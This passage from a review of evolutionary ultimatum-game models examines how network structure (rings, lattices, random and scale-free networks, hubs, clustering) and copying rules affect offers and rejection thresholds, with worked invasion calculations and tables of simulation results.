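The mutants would not spread if they accepted low offers. Suppose the residents offer 0.1 and the mutants offer 0.4 but accept 0.1. The last mutant now earns 1.7 and the first resident 2.3, and the expected number of mutants in the two places drops to 0.9. Rejecting the resident's offer helps the mutant here because the resident is one of the few players the mutant competes with for a place.

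A small group of mutants has more trouble spreading at first because its members have fewer partners of their own type. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.43 for two adjacent mutants and about 0.26 for a single one. None of these limits depends on what the residents offer. Mutants who offer 0.4 and demand nearly as much reject both 0.3 and 0.05, so they spread equally well against residents who offer either amount. Offers can therefore rise through a series of small invasions, each by players slightly more generous and more demanding than the last.

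On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, a block of nine mutants is likely to spread if *p* is below 0.342. Iranzo and colleagues report that Page's team found offers of about 34% on both the ring and the lattice. But according to Wedgwood, that figure is the limit for the block on the lattice, and a ring with two neighbours per player supports higher offers. Wedgwood's own simulations are consistent with this. On such a ring, the average offer was 0.42 and the average threshold was 0.39. On the lattice, the average offer was 0.24 with 100 players, 0.31 with 2,500 and 0.33 with 10,000.

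Local play did not protect strict players when Wedgwood allowed only two offers, 0.01 and 0.49, and made selection weak. On a ring with two neighbours, strict, self-interested and lenient players kept replacing one another. Strict players gained slightly on self-interested players, self-interested players displaced lenient ones, and lenient and strict players were evenly matched. With four neighbours, self-interested players became more common, and on the square lattice they took over.

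The choice of offers probably explains much of this. An offer of 0.49 is only just below the limit of one half for a border on the ring, and well above the limit of 0.34 for a small block on the lattice. Weak selection hardly changes the lattice limit. Players who can choose any offer may settle at 0.3, where clusters can grow, but Wedgwood's strict players could not make that offer. Lenient players can still weaken a cluster of strict players by drifting in behind its border, where nobody makes low offers.

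### Separate thresholds on a square lattice

Iranzo and colleagues also ran their lattice simulations with offers and thresholds evolving separately, again with four neighbours per player. The table gives the average final offer and then the average final threshold.

| Whom players copy | Roles | Copying | 1,600 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour who earned more | each role once | exact | 0.404, 0.366 | 0.319, 0.222 |
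| Random neighbour who earned more | each role once | small errors | 0.401, 0.383 | 0.306, 0.219 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | random | exact | 0.405, 0.363 | 0.318, 0.223 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | random | small errors | 0.377, 0.357 | 0.267, 0.221 |
| Best-paid neighbour | random | exact | 0.354, 0.341 | 0.285, 0.189 |
| Best-paid neighbour | random | small errors | 0.336, 0.330 | 0.250, 0.245 |
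| Best-paid neighbour | each role once | small errors | 0.015, 0.014 | 0.012, 0.011 |

In the remaining combination, players copied their best-paid neighbour exactly and took each role once. Several strategies then coexisted in stable clusters, as they did when offers equalled thresholds.

Six of the seven rows show altruistic punishment in the modellers' sense, with thresholds well above zero. On the larger lattice, players' thresholds are only slightly below their offers, and Iranzo and colleagues call such players quasi-empathetic. The populations are still less fair than those with tied offers and thresholds, where both usually reached one half.

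The offers on the larger lattice are close to the human average, but the thresholds are too high, so the gap between the two is only 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.144 in people. The smaller lattice often gives a wider gap of about 0.1, and Iranzo and colleagues suggest that human behaviour may have evolved in small groups.

However, the averages for the smaller lattice are a poor guide to individual behaviour. Each run ends with everyone using nearly the same strategy, and in some runs the common threshold is close to zero. The wider gap comes from averaging over runs with very different thresholds, whereas in human populations the thresholds differ between individuals. Chance also affects the outcome, because the 100 random starting players may include nobody whose offer and threshold are both moderate and nearly equal. When Iranzo and colleagues added a few players with offers and thresholds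 near one quarter, the usual result returned.

Doubling the number of neighbours from four to eight lowered offers and thresholds only moderately. With random roles, small errors and copying from a random neighbour, the average offer fell from 0.377 to 0.309 and the average threshold from 0.357 to 0.284. With more neighbours, more runs end with a threshold close to zero, although Iranzo and colleagues say this becomes important only well above eight neighbours.

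### Beating one neighbour at a time

Iranzo and colleagues begin their explanation of these numbers with the early disappearance of self-interested players, who offer and demand almost nothing. When offers and thresholds first range evenly from 0 to 1, such a player earns 1/2 per meeting, which is also the population average. If selection then removes all values above 1/2, the average payoff is still 1/2, but the self-interested player, who depends on what others offer, earns only 1/4. These players therefore die out early, even on the larger lattice, and only copying errors can bring them back.

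By this stage, nearly everyone has *q* ≤ *p* ≤ 1/2. Iranzo and colleagues then ask which strategy is most likely to earn more than a single neighbour. They describe a player by three lengths, *a* = 1/2 − *p*, *b* = *p* − *q* and *c* = *q*, which add up to 1/2. If the neighbour's strategy can lie anywhere in the remaining range with equal probability, the player earns more than the neighbour with probability

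*G* = 4*c*² + 8*ab* + 8*ac*

and less with probability

*F* = 4*a*² + 4*b*² + 8*bc*.

The term 4*c*² covers neighbours whose offer and threshold are both below *q*. The player rejects their offers, but they accept the player's, so the player earns 1 − *p* and the neighbour earns *p*. The other two terms in *G* cover neighbours who offer more than *p* and accept *p*. Both deals go through, and the neighbour gives away more than the player does.

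Under these formulas, a player who offers 0.3 and accepts anything earns more than the neighbour with probability 0.48. Raising the acceptance threshold to 0.2 increases this probability to 0.64, and raising it to 0.3 increases it to 0.84. The best strategy in this contest is *p* = *q* = 1/2, which beats every neighbour in this range who offers and demands less.

A player has four neighbours, however, and compares total payoffs. Someone who completes only one deal with each of them may beat each in direct play and still earn less than a neighbour who does well elsewhere. Iranzo and colleagues allow for this by leaving out encounters in which only one of the two deals goes through. The probabilities become

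*G* = 8*ab* + 8*ac* and *F* = 4*b*² + 8*bc*.

Since *b* + *c* equals *p*, the new *G* is 8*p*(1/2 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/4. The threshold *q* no longer affects *G*, but *F* falls to zero when *q* equals *p*, because the player then never accepts a smaller share than they offer. The best strategy is therefore *p* = *q* = 1/4.

The offers in the simulations lie between the two answers and, apart from the exception, range from 0.34 to 0.41 on the larger lattice. This is only rough support, because the interval from 1/4 to 1/2 is wide. The second calculation also leaves out encounters in which rejecting an offer puts the player ahead. These are not rare, since Iranzo and colleagues admit that quasi-empathetic players complete only one deal in most of their meetings. The argument explains why moderate, nearly equal offers and thresholds do well early on, when strategies are still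 diverse, but not why they last once players have become similar.

### Why one combination of rules leads back to zero

The exception in the table shows that high offers and thresholds need not last. When players copy their best-paid neighbour with small errors and take each role once, offers and thresholds first settle well above zero, then gradually fall to about 0.015.

Suppose everyone offers and demands about 0.4, with tiny differences. Two neighbours usually complete one of their two deals, so a player with four neighbours earns about 2. If an error gives one player a slightly lower threshold than the rest, that player accepts all four offers, has about half of their own accepted, and earns about 2.8. The neighbours earn only about 2.3 each, even though they now have one responder who is certain to accept. They therefore copy the player with the lower threshold, and it spreads.

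In Iranzo and colleagues' analysis, this works only if the common offer is above one fifth, so it explains the start of the decline better than the end. The advantage is also hard to pass on, because copying errors within the new cluster are as large as the difference between the cluster and everyone else. The cluster therefore does not spread as a unit, and more players with low thresholds have to appear one after another. This is slow, and either assigning roles at random or choosing at random whom to copy is enough to stop it.

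Iranzo and colleagues conclude that high offers survive in the other cases because no effective evolution follows the early stage. Punishment is therefore less secure than on Page's ring, where stricter mutants can keep invading a population that has become more lenient in its offers and demands. On the lattice, the decline in rejection stops mainly because selection can no longer act on small improvements. Any change that allowed selection to act on them would threaten the result, and removing the randomness from roles and from the choice of neighbour was one such change.

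The size of the errors also matters, since an error of at most 0.001 cannot turn a player who demands 0.4 into one who accepts anything. Iranzo and colleagues nevertheless expect experiments always to show fair behaviour, because real populations always have some social or spatial structure. That claim is too strong, because thresholds do not stay high in their own exception, which uses exactly the same lattice as the cases where they do.

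### Fewer neighbours or more clustering?

A player on a lattice or ring has few neighbours, and those neighbours are close to one another. Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, investigated which of these features matters. They used the same inheritance rule for strategies as on Page's ring, in populations of 1,000 to 10,000 players, and averaged offers and thresholds over a million generations after an equally long settling period.

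Kuperman and Risau Gusman compared rings with regular random networks, where clustering is close to zero. On the rings, each player has the same number of neighbours on both sides. With two on each side, half of the pairs among a player's four neighbours are linked, so clustering is 0.5. With three on each side, it is 0.6.

They also built networks between the two extremes. Starting from a ring, they repeatedly picked two links at random and swapped partners, so that the links A–B and C–D became A–D and C–B, for example. These swaps gradually break up the neighbourhoods and reduce clustering, without changing anyone's number of neighbours.

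With four or six neighbours, the average offer rose almost linearly with clustering. Adding neighbours lowered offers, and on random networks even a small increase brought them much closer to zero. Offers fell more slowly on rings, where clustering rises with the number of neighbours. When everyone was linked to everyone else, thresholds fell first and then offers, until both were near zero.

Kuperman and Risau Gusman conclude that high clustering leads to average offers of around 50% and low clustering to offers close to zero. The claim about low clustering is too sweeping, because they also found offers well above the self-interested outcome on random networks with very few neighbours. They suggest that differences in social organisation could explain why behaviour in the ultimatum game varies between cultures. The simulations show that this is possible in principle, but testing it would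 require measuring who deals with whom in those societies.

### Two linked mutants with four neighbours each

Kuperman and Risau Gusman used an invasion test to show how clustering could help. Two linked mutants appear in a large population in which everyone has four neighbours. As before, the mutants offer *p* and reject the residents' lower offers, while the residents accept *p*. Each mutant earns 1 from the other mutant and 1 − *p* from each of three residents. The payoffs are:

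| Player | Payoff | With *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant | *m* = 4 − 3*p* | 3.4 |
| Resident who touches no mutant | *r*₀ = 4 | 4.0 |
| Resident who touches one mutant | *r*₁ = 3 + *p* | 3.2 |
| Resident who touches both mutants | *r*₂ = 2 + 2*p* | 2.4 |

On a random network, two adjacent mutants almost never share a neighbour, so six residents have one mutant neighbour each. On a ring with two neighbours on each side, the mutants share two neighbours, and two other residents have one mutant neighbour each.

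Each place passes to a mutant with a probability equal to the mutants' share of the total payoff earned there and in the four neighbouring places. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of mutants in the next generation. On the random network it is

4*m*/(2*m* + 3*r*₁) + 6*m*/(*m* + *r*₁ + 3*r*₀),

and on the ring it is

4*m*/(2*m* + *r*₁ + 2*r*₂) + 4*m*/(2*m* + *r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂) + 2*m*/(*m* + 2*r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂).

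In both formulas, the first term counts the places that mutants already hold, and the rest counts the places they may gain. If every player earned the same, selection would favour neither type, and both formulas should give 2 mutants. They do: the random network gives 4/5 + 6/5 = 2, and the ring gives 4/5 + 4/5 + 2/5 = 2. The formulas in Kuperman and Risau Gusman's appendix omit a factor of 2 in the terms for places the mutants may gain, so they would give only 1.4 in this case.

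At *p* = 0.2, the mutants shrink on the random network and grow on the ring:

| Place | Random network: number of places | Chance of a mutant there next | Ring: number of places | Chance of a mutant there next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by a mutant | 2 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Resident who touches both mutants | 0 | – | 2 | 0.41 |
| Resident who touches one mutant | 6 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of mutants | | 1.93 | | 2.15 |

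On both networks, the mutants earn 3.4, and their rejections and offers together reduce the residents' total payoff by 4.8. Six residents lose 0.8 each on the random network, whereas on the ring the two shared neighbours, who are the mutants' closest competitors, lose 1.6 each. The expected number of mutants is above two when *p* is below about 0.15 on the random network and below about 0.29 on the ring.

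Kuperman and Risau Gusman treat such limits as a rough lower bound on the average offer, because a pair of mutants that offer and demand slightly more could invade a population below the limit. The bound is only approximate because the mutants may spread for one generation and then stop, a small population may drift below the bound by chance, and a larger cluster may be able to spread where a pair cannot.

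### Triangles, squares and changing partners

In 2012, Iranzo and colleagues questioned whether clustering was the cause. They built a ring on which each player is linked to the players two and three places away on either side, but not to the adjacent ones. Each player still has four neighbours, but none of those neighbours are linked to each other, so clustering is zero. Offers and thresholds were the same as on the ordinary ring.

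The square lattice gives another reason for doubt, because its clustering is also zero when players have four neighbours. Wedgwood simulated 100 players on several networks with the same rule for inheriting strategies:

| Network | Neighbours | Clustering | Average offer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
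| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Random network | 4 | near 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random network | 8 | near 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With four neighbours, the average offer on the square lattice is more than twice that on the random network, even though neither has much clustering. In a well-mixed population of the same size, offers averaged 0.08 to 0.11 when mutations were small, so random links did little or nothing to keep offers higher here. Wedgwood warns that some of these populations may not have settled, and the networks are small, but the differences between the ring, the lattice and the random network are large.

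Clustering counts only triangles, so it leaves out the square lattice's many loops of four players. Two neighbours of the same player often share another neighbour on the lattice, but rarely do in a random network. These loops help larger groups of mutants stay compact. A block of nine on the square lattice has 12 links to residents, whereas nine connected mutants in a random network typically have 20. A mutant earns *p* less from a link to a resident than from a link to another mutant, so the compact block loses much less.

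Triangles help the smallest groups of mutants spread. Under the rule for inheriting strategies that Page's team and Kuperman and Risau Gusman used, a linked pair of mutants spreads on a square lattice, or on a ring without triangles, only if *p* is below about 0.17. That limit is barely above the 0.15 for the random network and well below the 0.29 for the ordinary ring. But a block of nine mutants on the square lattice can spread at values of *p* up to 0.34, so a test with only two mutants exaggerates the importance of triangles. Exchanging the partners of randomly chosen links also destroys loops of every length, not only triangles, so the nearly linear relation between clustering and offers cannot show that triangles are responsible.

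Iranzo and colleagues also removed the fixed neighbourhoods. In a network where everyone had four neighbours, they moved all players to random places after each round of play and copying. Each player dealt with many different people over a few rounds, but only four at a time. Offers and thresholds ended somewhat lower than with fixed neighbours, but still far above zero. A reshuffled ring and a reshuffled random network gave the same results, so the network's original shape no longer mattered.

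Compact clusters cannot explain this, because reshuffling breaks them up every round. Having only a few contacts per round seems to be enough when players copy a random neighbour who earned more, because they still compare themselves with people whose offers they have just accepted or rejected. With more contacts, each rejection affects the comparison less, and Iranzo and colleagues found that offers and thresholds fell.

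This direct effect still seems too weak to explain thresholds as high as those on the lattice. For a player and four partners, the small-group rule makes rejection worthwhile only when an offer is below one fifth. The early success of moderate strategies, followed by a lack of effective evolution, may explain the rest. This fits the 2011 simulations, but it also means that selection might not favour high thresholds if it could act on every small difference.

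Differences in how players copy one another also help explain why the results disagree. In 2011, Iranzo and colleagues contrasted their high offers with the low ones that Kuperman and Risau Gusman found on rewired networks, and attributed the difference to long-range links breaking up clusters. Their later reshuffling experiment weakens that explanation, because it broke up clusters more thoroughly and offers stayed high. Kuperman and Risau Gusman's players could inherit a strategy from a neighbour who earned less, whereas those of Iranzo and colleagues copied only neighbours who earned more. Because the two studies differed in both the network and the copying rule, comparing them cannot show which of the two lowered the offers.

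When all players have the same number of neighbours, these results support a narrower version of the claim that punishment arises on any network. Thresholds above zero can evolve on rings, lattices and random networks, and even when partners change every round, as long as each player has few contacts. The arrangement of links strongly affects how high the thresholds settle under one copying rule, but matters much less under another.

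### Local play between separate proposers and responders

The strength of selection also affects how much neighbourhoods matter. In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) modelled proposers and responders as two separate species, such as plants and insects that share a resource, with one of each at every lattice site. Weaker selection generally led to fairer strategies, and local and global interaction then gave similar results. Local interaction made strategies fairer than global interaction only when selection was stronger.

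This agrees with the models in which random error can keep thresholds high without any network. It also suggests that neighbourhoods may help keep thresholds high even when rejection does not hold back a rival. If responders compete only with other responders, making a proposer poorer gives a responder no direct advantage. Selection could still favour rejection if stingy proposers nearby die out and the responder's descendants have more generous neighbours as a result.

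## Random and scale-free networks: does punishment arise on both?

Everyone on a ring or lattice has the same number of neighbours, but the number of contacts people have varies far more. Sinatra and colleagues therefore asked whether a few very well-connected players, or hubs, change the outcome. Earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma suggested that they might, because cooperation did best on scale-free networks, where hubs helped it spread.

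The study compared an Erdős–Rényi random network with a scale-free one, each with 10,000 players and an average of four neighbours per player. Players started with random strategies. After each round, they could copy a randomly chosen neighbour who had a higher total payoff, with a larger lead making this more likely.

Strategies are copied exactly and there is no mutation, so any strategy present at the end was there at the start. Sinatra and colleagues ran the model for about 20,000 rounds, until strategies settled, and averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs, each with a new network and new starting strategies.

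### The three settings

Sinatra and colleagues ran the model with empathetic players (*p* = *q*), pragmatic players (*p* = 1 − *q*), and players whose offers and thresholds were independent.

| Setting | Random network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = *q* | Offers peak near 0.5, with a short tail below | Offers peak near 0.5 but spread more widely, and some above 0.5 survive |
| *p* = 1 − *q* | Offers peak near 0.5, with a short tail above and none below | Offers peak near 0.5, with a longer tail above and none below |
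| Independent: offers | Nearly all close to 0.3 | Peak near 0.3, but cover the whole range from 0 to 1 |
| Independent: thresholds | Below about 0.4 | Slightly higher, but very rarely above 0.5 |

Results on the networks largely match the calculations for a well-mixed population. On the random network, empathetic players who offer more than half and pragmatic players who offer less lose early and disappear within about 100 rounds.

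Only the independent setting tests whether punishment can survive when players are free to make good offers and accept bad ones. Thresholds are well below one half, but most are above zero. Most players on both networks offer at least as much as they demand, and a few would accept any offer.

Sinatra and colleagues write in their conclusion that offers fall to 40% on both networks, but in their results they give about 30% for both the peak and the average. Neither figure is implausible, since Iranzo and colleagues found an average of about 40% using the same copying rule on a large square lattice. At either figure, these populations show altruistic punishment in the modellers' sense without being fair.

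### What a hub can afford

The wider spread on scale-free networks comes from the hubs. To show why, Sinatra and colleagues consider a single hub among empathetic players who have already settled on one half. Suppose the hub has *k* neighbours, each of whom earns 1 from each of four other contacts.

A selfish hub offers and demands less than half. Its neighbours reject its offers, but it accepts theirs, so it earns *k*/2 in total. Each neighbour earns 4 from the other contacts and 1/2 from the hub. The hub earns at least as much as its neighbours if

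*k*/2 ≥ 4 + 1/2,

which means that it needs at least nine neighbours. Players only copy someone who earned more, so a hub with nine or more neighbours keeps its selfish strategy.

A generous hub offers and demands a share *p* above one half. Its neighbours accept its offers, while it rejects theirs, so it earns *k*(1 − *p*) and each neighbour earns 4 + *p*. The hub keeps its strategy if

*p* ≤ (*k* − 4)/(*k* + 1).

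Sinatra and colleagues leave out the small amount each neighbour receives from the hub, which gives the simpler limit 1 − 4/*k*. For a hub with 40 neighbours, this limit is 0.90 and the full one is 0.88.

| Hub's neighbours | Highest offer the hub can keep making | Chance that a neighbour who looks at a selfish hub copies it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
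| 100 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The hub's lead grows as its neighbours copy it, because players with identical strategies complete both deals. A selfish hub with 40 neighbours earns 20 at first and 40 once all of them have copied it.

Scale-free networks contain many players in this position. The standard type grows by adding players one at a time, each linking to two existing players and favouring the well connected. In such a network of 10,000 players, about 670 have at least nine neighbours and about 37 have at least 40. A random network of the same size has about 210 players with at least nine neighbours, but hardly any with more than twelve. The highest offer a player with twelve neighbours can keep making is 0.62, which helps explain why offers well above one half vanish on random networks.

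Pragmatic players lose even less by being generous. A hub that offers *p* accepts anything above 1 − *p*, so both deals go through and it earns 3/2 − *p* from each neighbour. With eleven neighbours, it can give away the whole sum and still earn as much as they do. But a pragmatic hub that offers less than half demands more than half, so it reaches no deals and earns nothing, however many neighbours it has. Offers below one half therefore disappear on both networks.

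Sinatra and colleagues worked out the hub's payoffs only for the linked settings, but the same reasoning applies when thresholds are independent. Suppose the neighbours offer 0.3 and demand 0.2, and a hub with 40 neighbours offers 0.4. If the hub accepts everything, it earns 36. If it demands 0.35, it rejects every offer it receives and earns 24, while its neighbours earn 4.4 each. The high threshold reduces the hub's income by a third, but its neighbours may still copy that threshold because the hub earns more than five times as much as each of them.

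A hub cannot spread every threshold in this way. If it offers 0.3 but demands 0.4, it and any neighbour who copies it will reject each other's offers. Its payoff falls from 28 to 0 as the strategy spreads. A strategy succeeds in the long run only if its users accept one another's offers, which fits the finding that most players offer at least as much as they demand.

### Many outcomes across runs, few strategies within each

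The distribution of offers on scale-free networks combines the final strategies from many runs, so its spread does not show that generous and mean players coexist in one population. Within a single run, far fewer strategies survive on the scale-free network than on the random one. Sinatra and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of different strategies left at the end by the number of players, and found the same contrast in all three settings.

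Hubs explain both findings. In one run, a hub that happens to start with an offer of 0.6 may spread it to most of the network, and in the next run a different hub may spread 0.2. Each population is therefore fairly uniform but differs from the others. On the random network no player has so much influence, so more strategies remain in each run and the average hardly changes between runs.

The calculation for a single hub leaves out competition between hubs. When all offers are accepted, a hub with 100 neighbours earns 100 and one with 40 earns 40. If the smaller hub compares itself with the larger one, it copies the larger hub's strategy with probability 60/200, or 0.3. The strategies of the best-connected hubs can therefore spread to other hubs as well as to ordinary players.

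Sinatra and colleagues report some degree of altruistic behaviour only on scale-free networks, because high offers persist there. The hub argument gives less reason to call this altruism. A hub's many contacts leave it richer than its neighbours even when it makes high offers, and its offer depends largely on its random starting strategy.

### Two sparse networks do not stand for every topology

Sinatra and colleagues conclude that altruistic punishment arises "regardless of the underlying topology". Their simulations support this for two networks that differ greatly in how evenly contacts are spread among players, but in both the average player has only four contacts.

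Sinatra and colleagues also increased clustering on scale-free networks from 0 to 0.7, using a method that leaves most other properties roughly the same. Thresholds hardly changed, and offers rose once clustering exceeded 0.2. These results make the claim more convincing for networks with triangles, although the researchers decline to draw a general conclusion about clustering.

The number of contacts is a more serious limit on the claim that punishment arises *regardless of topology*. Kuperman and Risau Gusman found that independent offers and thresholds fall close to zero in a well-mixed population, where everyone is connected to everyone else. The claim would have to cover this network too. Sinatra and colleagues analysed a well-mixed population only for the settings in which offers and thresholds are linked, which leave out the free-riders who eliminate punishment in the full game.

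Other simulations gave similar results for the fully connected case. *Strong reciprocity, social structure, and the evolution of fair allocations* (2009) reports that average offers fell as players gained more neighbours, but matched the theoretical prediction only when every player could deal with every other, and otherwise stayed above it. Fair offers also evolved among players arranged in a line even when nobody could punish, so generous offers on a network do not prove that punishment sustains them.

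Krakovská and Hanel (2025), in *More Than Opinions*, likewise found offers of only 3% to 9% in fully connected populations. Their players age, have children and starve if they earn too little, so the result doesn't depend on the simple copying rules of the older models. Together, these results rule out the broadest reading of the claim, that any network is enough for punishment to arise. Players must also have few enough contacts.

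### When strategies can mutate

The lack of mutation could also have kept thresholds high. At the start, about 50 of the 10,000 players combine an offer between 0.3 and 0.4 with a threshold below 0.05. Such lenient players undermine punishment in a well-mixed population. If they die out in the first rounds, while many offers are still extreme, exact copying cannot bring them back.

Hubs make this problem worse. Once a hub's strategy has spread and the players using it accept one another's offers, selection no longer favours high or low thresholds. Thresholds can then stay high for the rest of the run because no new player arrives to make or accept a low offer.

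*Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) included small mutations and found much lower values. In its basic model, each copied offer and threshold changes by up to 0.001 in either direction. On a scale-free network of 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours, the average offer was 0.12 and the average threshold 0.10. Offers were about 0.15 on a ring with 40 neighbours per player and below 0.10 in a well-mixed population.

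A threshold of 0.10 is above zero, but it is weak punishment, and the scale-free network did little better than no network at all. Mutation may not be the only cause. Zheng and colleagues used the same rule for inheriting strategies as Page's team did on the ring, so their players sometimes copy someone who earned less, which players in Sinatra and colleagues' model never do.

Iranzo and colleagues' lattice results suggest the copying rule is at least part of the explanation. When players took both roles, errors hardly changed thresholds under Sinatra and colleagues' rule, but errors of the same size brought thresholds close to zero when players copied their best-paid neighbour. Running Sinatra and colleagues' rule with mutation on a scale-free network would show whether mutation or the copying rule matters more there.

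### When payoffs do not depend on the number of contacts

Hubs are influential because payoffs add up over all neighbours. If players instead compared their average payoff per neighbour, the selfish hub in the example would earn 0.5 per contact, while its neighbours would earn 0.9 per contact (4.5 from five contacts). A generous hub would do even worse. Neither hub could keep its strategy for long, however many neighbours it had.

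Adding up payoffs makes sense if each contact is a separate source of income, such as a customer, but less sense if a person with many contacts spends less time on each. Averaging payoffs would remove the hubs' advantage on the scale-free network, but it would matter less on the random network, where numbers of contacts vary less. The hubs' advantage therefore cannot explain why thresholds remain above zero on both networks.

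Which kind of network produces more self-interested outcomes can depend on how players make decisions. In *Effect of network topology on the evolutionary ultimatum game* (2016), players alternate between roles, and each has an offer level and a minimum acceptable net profit, which can be negative. In this model, networks with unequal degrees gave more self-interested outcomes than those with similar degrees, whereas Sinatra and colleagues found that high offers survived only on the scale-free network. *Critical behavior in an evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (2007) also reports that offers and rejection levels vary with the social structure.

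The effect of a scale-free network on punishment depends on how roles are assigned as well as how payoffs are counted. Krakovská and Hanel describe a model by Wu and colleagues in which a player's number of connections on such a network determines their role. Thresholds reached 0.2 at most, and only when the poorly connected players made the proposals.

### What a few fair acts do in different populations

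Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens if people are occasionally fair for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In each round, every player offers half and demands half with probability ρ, and otherwise uses their current strategy. After the games, everyone copies strategies in the usual way, so a neighbour can adopt the even split from someone who was fair only for that round.

| Population | Share of fair acts needed | Change |
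|---|---|---|
| Ring, 40 neighbours each | Sometimes enough above 1%, always above 5% | Sudden |
| Well-mixed | Much the same from a random start, about 10% from a selfish start | Sudden |
| Random network, average of 4 neighbours | Sometimes enough above 1%, always above 5%; about 7.5% from a selfish start | Sudden |
| Scale-free network, average of 4 neighbours | 2% | Gradual |

On the ring, the change starts with a cluster of fair players. If one forms early, it expands until everyone offers half, but if none forms, the population ends up with low offers. The same probability of fair acts can therefore lead to either result. Once the population is fair, a probability of about 1% is enough to keep it fair.

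Zheng and colleagues explain the sudden change with a version of the replicator equation for a large well-mixed population. Let *f* be the share of players whose ordinary strategy is to offer and demand half. The others offer and demand a low amount, but act fairly with probability ρ. A player of either type therefore meets fair behaviour with probability

*a* = *f* + (1 − *f*)ρ.

Fair players earn *a* − 1/2 more than the others, so they do better only if more than half of the behaviour they meet is fair. Adding the low players who switch to fairness at rate ρ gives

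d*f*/d*t* = *f*(1 − *f*)(*a* − 1/2) + ρ(1 − *f*).

If ρ is zero, this is the contest between strict and self-interested players in the two-offer game, except that the higher offer is now one half, so fair players win only if they start as more than half of the population. With ρ = 0.03, a population that starts with few fair players settles at about 8%, but it becomes completely fair if the share ever exceeds 41%. With ρ = 0.05, the two figures are 18% and 30%. They meet when ρ reaches

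1/2 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.053,

and above that value the population becomes fair from any starting point.

The equation gives roughly the right size for the effect, but it includes only two types of player and leaves out the lenient players who undermine strict ones elsewhere. Fairness still spreads in the simulations, where offers and thresholds can change separately. The constantly repeated fair acts include rejecting any offer below half, which probably prevents lenient players from weakening punishment.

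Hubs again have a large effect. When only the best-connected player on the scale-free network sometimes acted fairly, the whole population became fair once that player did so in more than about 20% of rounds. Zheng and colleagues found that hubs were no more likely than other players to form fair clusters around themselves, which suggests that such clusters don't explain the hubs' influence. At low values of ρ, fairness fluctuated strongly, with long periods of low offers.

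These results cannot explain where punishment comes from, because every fair act already includes a willingness to reject low offers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume occasional fairness without explaining it. They show that populations respond differently to the same small amount of it. Enough fair acts can make all four populations fair, but the network affects how many are needed and whether the change is sudden.

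### Networks that change with the players

People also gain and lose contacts, and the network then depends on how the game goes. Deng, Tang and Zhang (2011) let links and strategies change together, starting from a lattice-like, random or scale-free network. Almost the same strategies evolved in each case, and fair division emerged at certain ratios of link updates to strategy updates.

This may not show that topology is irrelevant, because players who keep changing their links soon erase the network they started with. The three populations may have behaved alike because their networks became alike, or because the rule for changing links mattered more than the starting network.

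Krakovská and Hanel found that such a rule can matter a great deal. Their populations start as a ring of 250 players with eight neighbours each. Two players who reach a deal may have a child, who inherits one parent's strategy with small errors. The child has links to both parents and to about six other players. In some versions these other players are all neighbours of the parents, while in others some or all come from the whole population.

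When players had an equal chance of either role and could reproduce from birth, offers stayed at around 5% to 15% as long as each child had at least one random link. Offers were clearly higher when children linked only to their parents and their parents' neighbours. In that case, the population broke up into 4 to 17 separate clans, each with its own typical offer.

In other versions, players' roles depend on their status, which is based on age or wealth. Offers often exceeded one half if children had no random links. They reached about 90% when richer players were more likely to propose and nobody could reproduce before the age of 15. If low offers starve the poorer players, a small clan loses both partners and future parents, so richer proposers have a reason to be generous. Random links weaken that reason because the losses no longer fall mainly on the proposer's own clan.

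Average clustering was about 0.05 when all the extra links were random and about 0.5 when none were. Krakovská and Hanel note that this fits the earlier finding that clustering raises offers, but say they cannot isolate the cause because so many features of their model evolve together. They also ran a conventional model, without births, deaths or new links, on a network that had evolved with equal roles. Offers and thresholds were considerably lower than when the network was evolving. The same pattern of links can therefore produce different results depending on whether it is fixed or grows with the population.

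Most of the figures Krakovská and Hanel report are for offers. Offers of 90% are very generous, but they don't show that responders demand that much. The results are stronger evidence that social structure affects sharing than that it affects punishment.

Schank and Miller used separate groups from the start. Players bargain only with members of their own group, which splits when it reaches a maximum size, for example 20. The new group settles nearby or in a random place. Children sometimes move to another group, so strategies can spread through the whole population.

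Players must also collect enough resources to have a child and wait a minimum time between births. If this wait lasts 150 rounds and the average sum at stake is 1, a child requires 75 units, which is what players earn on average in that time when everyone makes the same offer and everyone accepts. Earning more does not shorten the wait, but players can carry the surplus over to the next child.

The wait made almost no difference in large well-mixed populations. High offers with clearly lower thresholds evolved reliably only when Schank and Miller combined the wait with groups. They ran the same model with and without groups and with and without the wait, so they could show that population structure was necessary but not enough. Sinatra and colleagues' two networks could not have shown this, since both have structure and neither limits how fast a successful player's strategy can spread.

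### Players who learn instead of copying

In all these models, strategies spread between players by imitation or inheritance. In another group of models, players learn only from their own experience. They neither compete with other players nor copy them, so two of the main ways a network can affect punishment are absent.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, study two players who meet repeatedly, one always as proposer and the other always as responder. The proposer chooses an offer and the responder a threshold, each from 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Both use Q-learning, in which a player keeps a running estimate of how much each choice will earn in the long run, given what both players did in the previous round. They choose at random 1% of the time and otherwise make the choice with the highest estimate.

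When only payoffs matter, proposers offer half about 85% of the time, and responders demand half about as often. The rest of the time, both mostly choose 0.3. The responder usually has a high threshold even though there is no network, no reputation among other players and no competition between proposer and responder.

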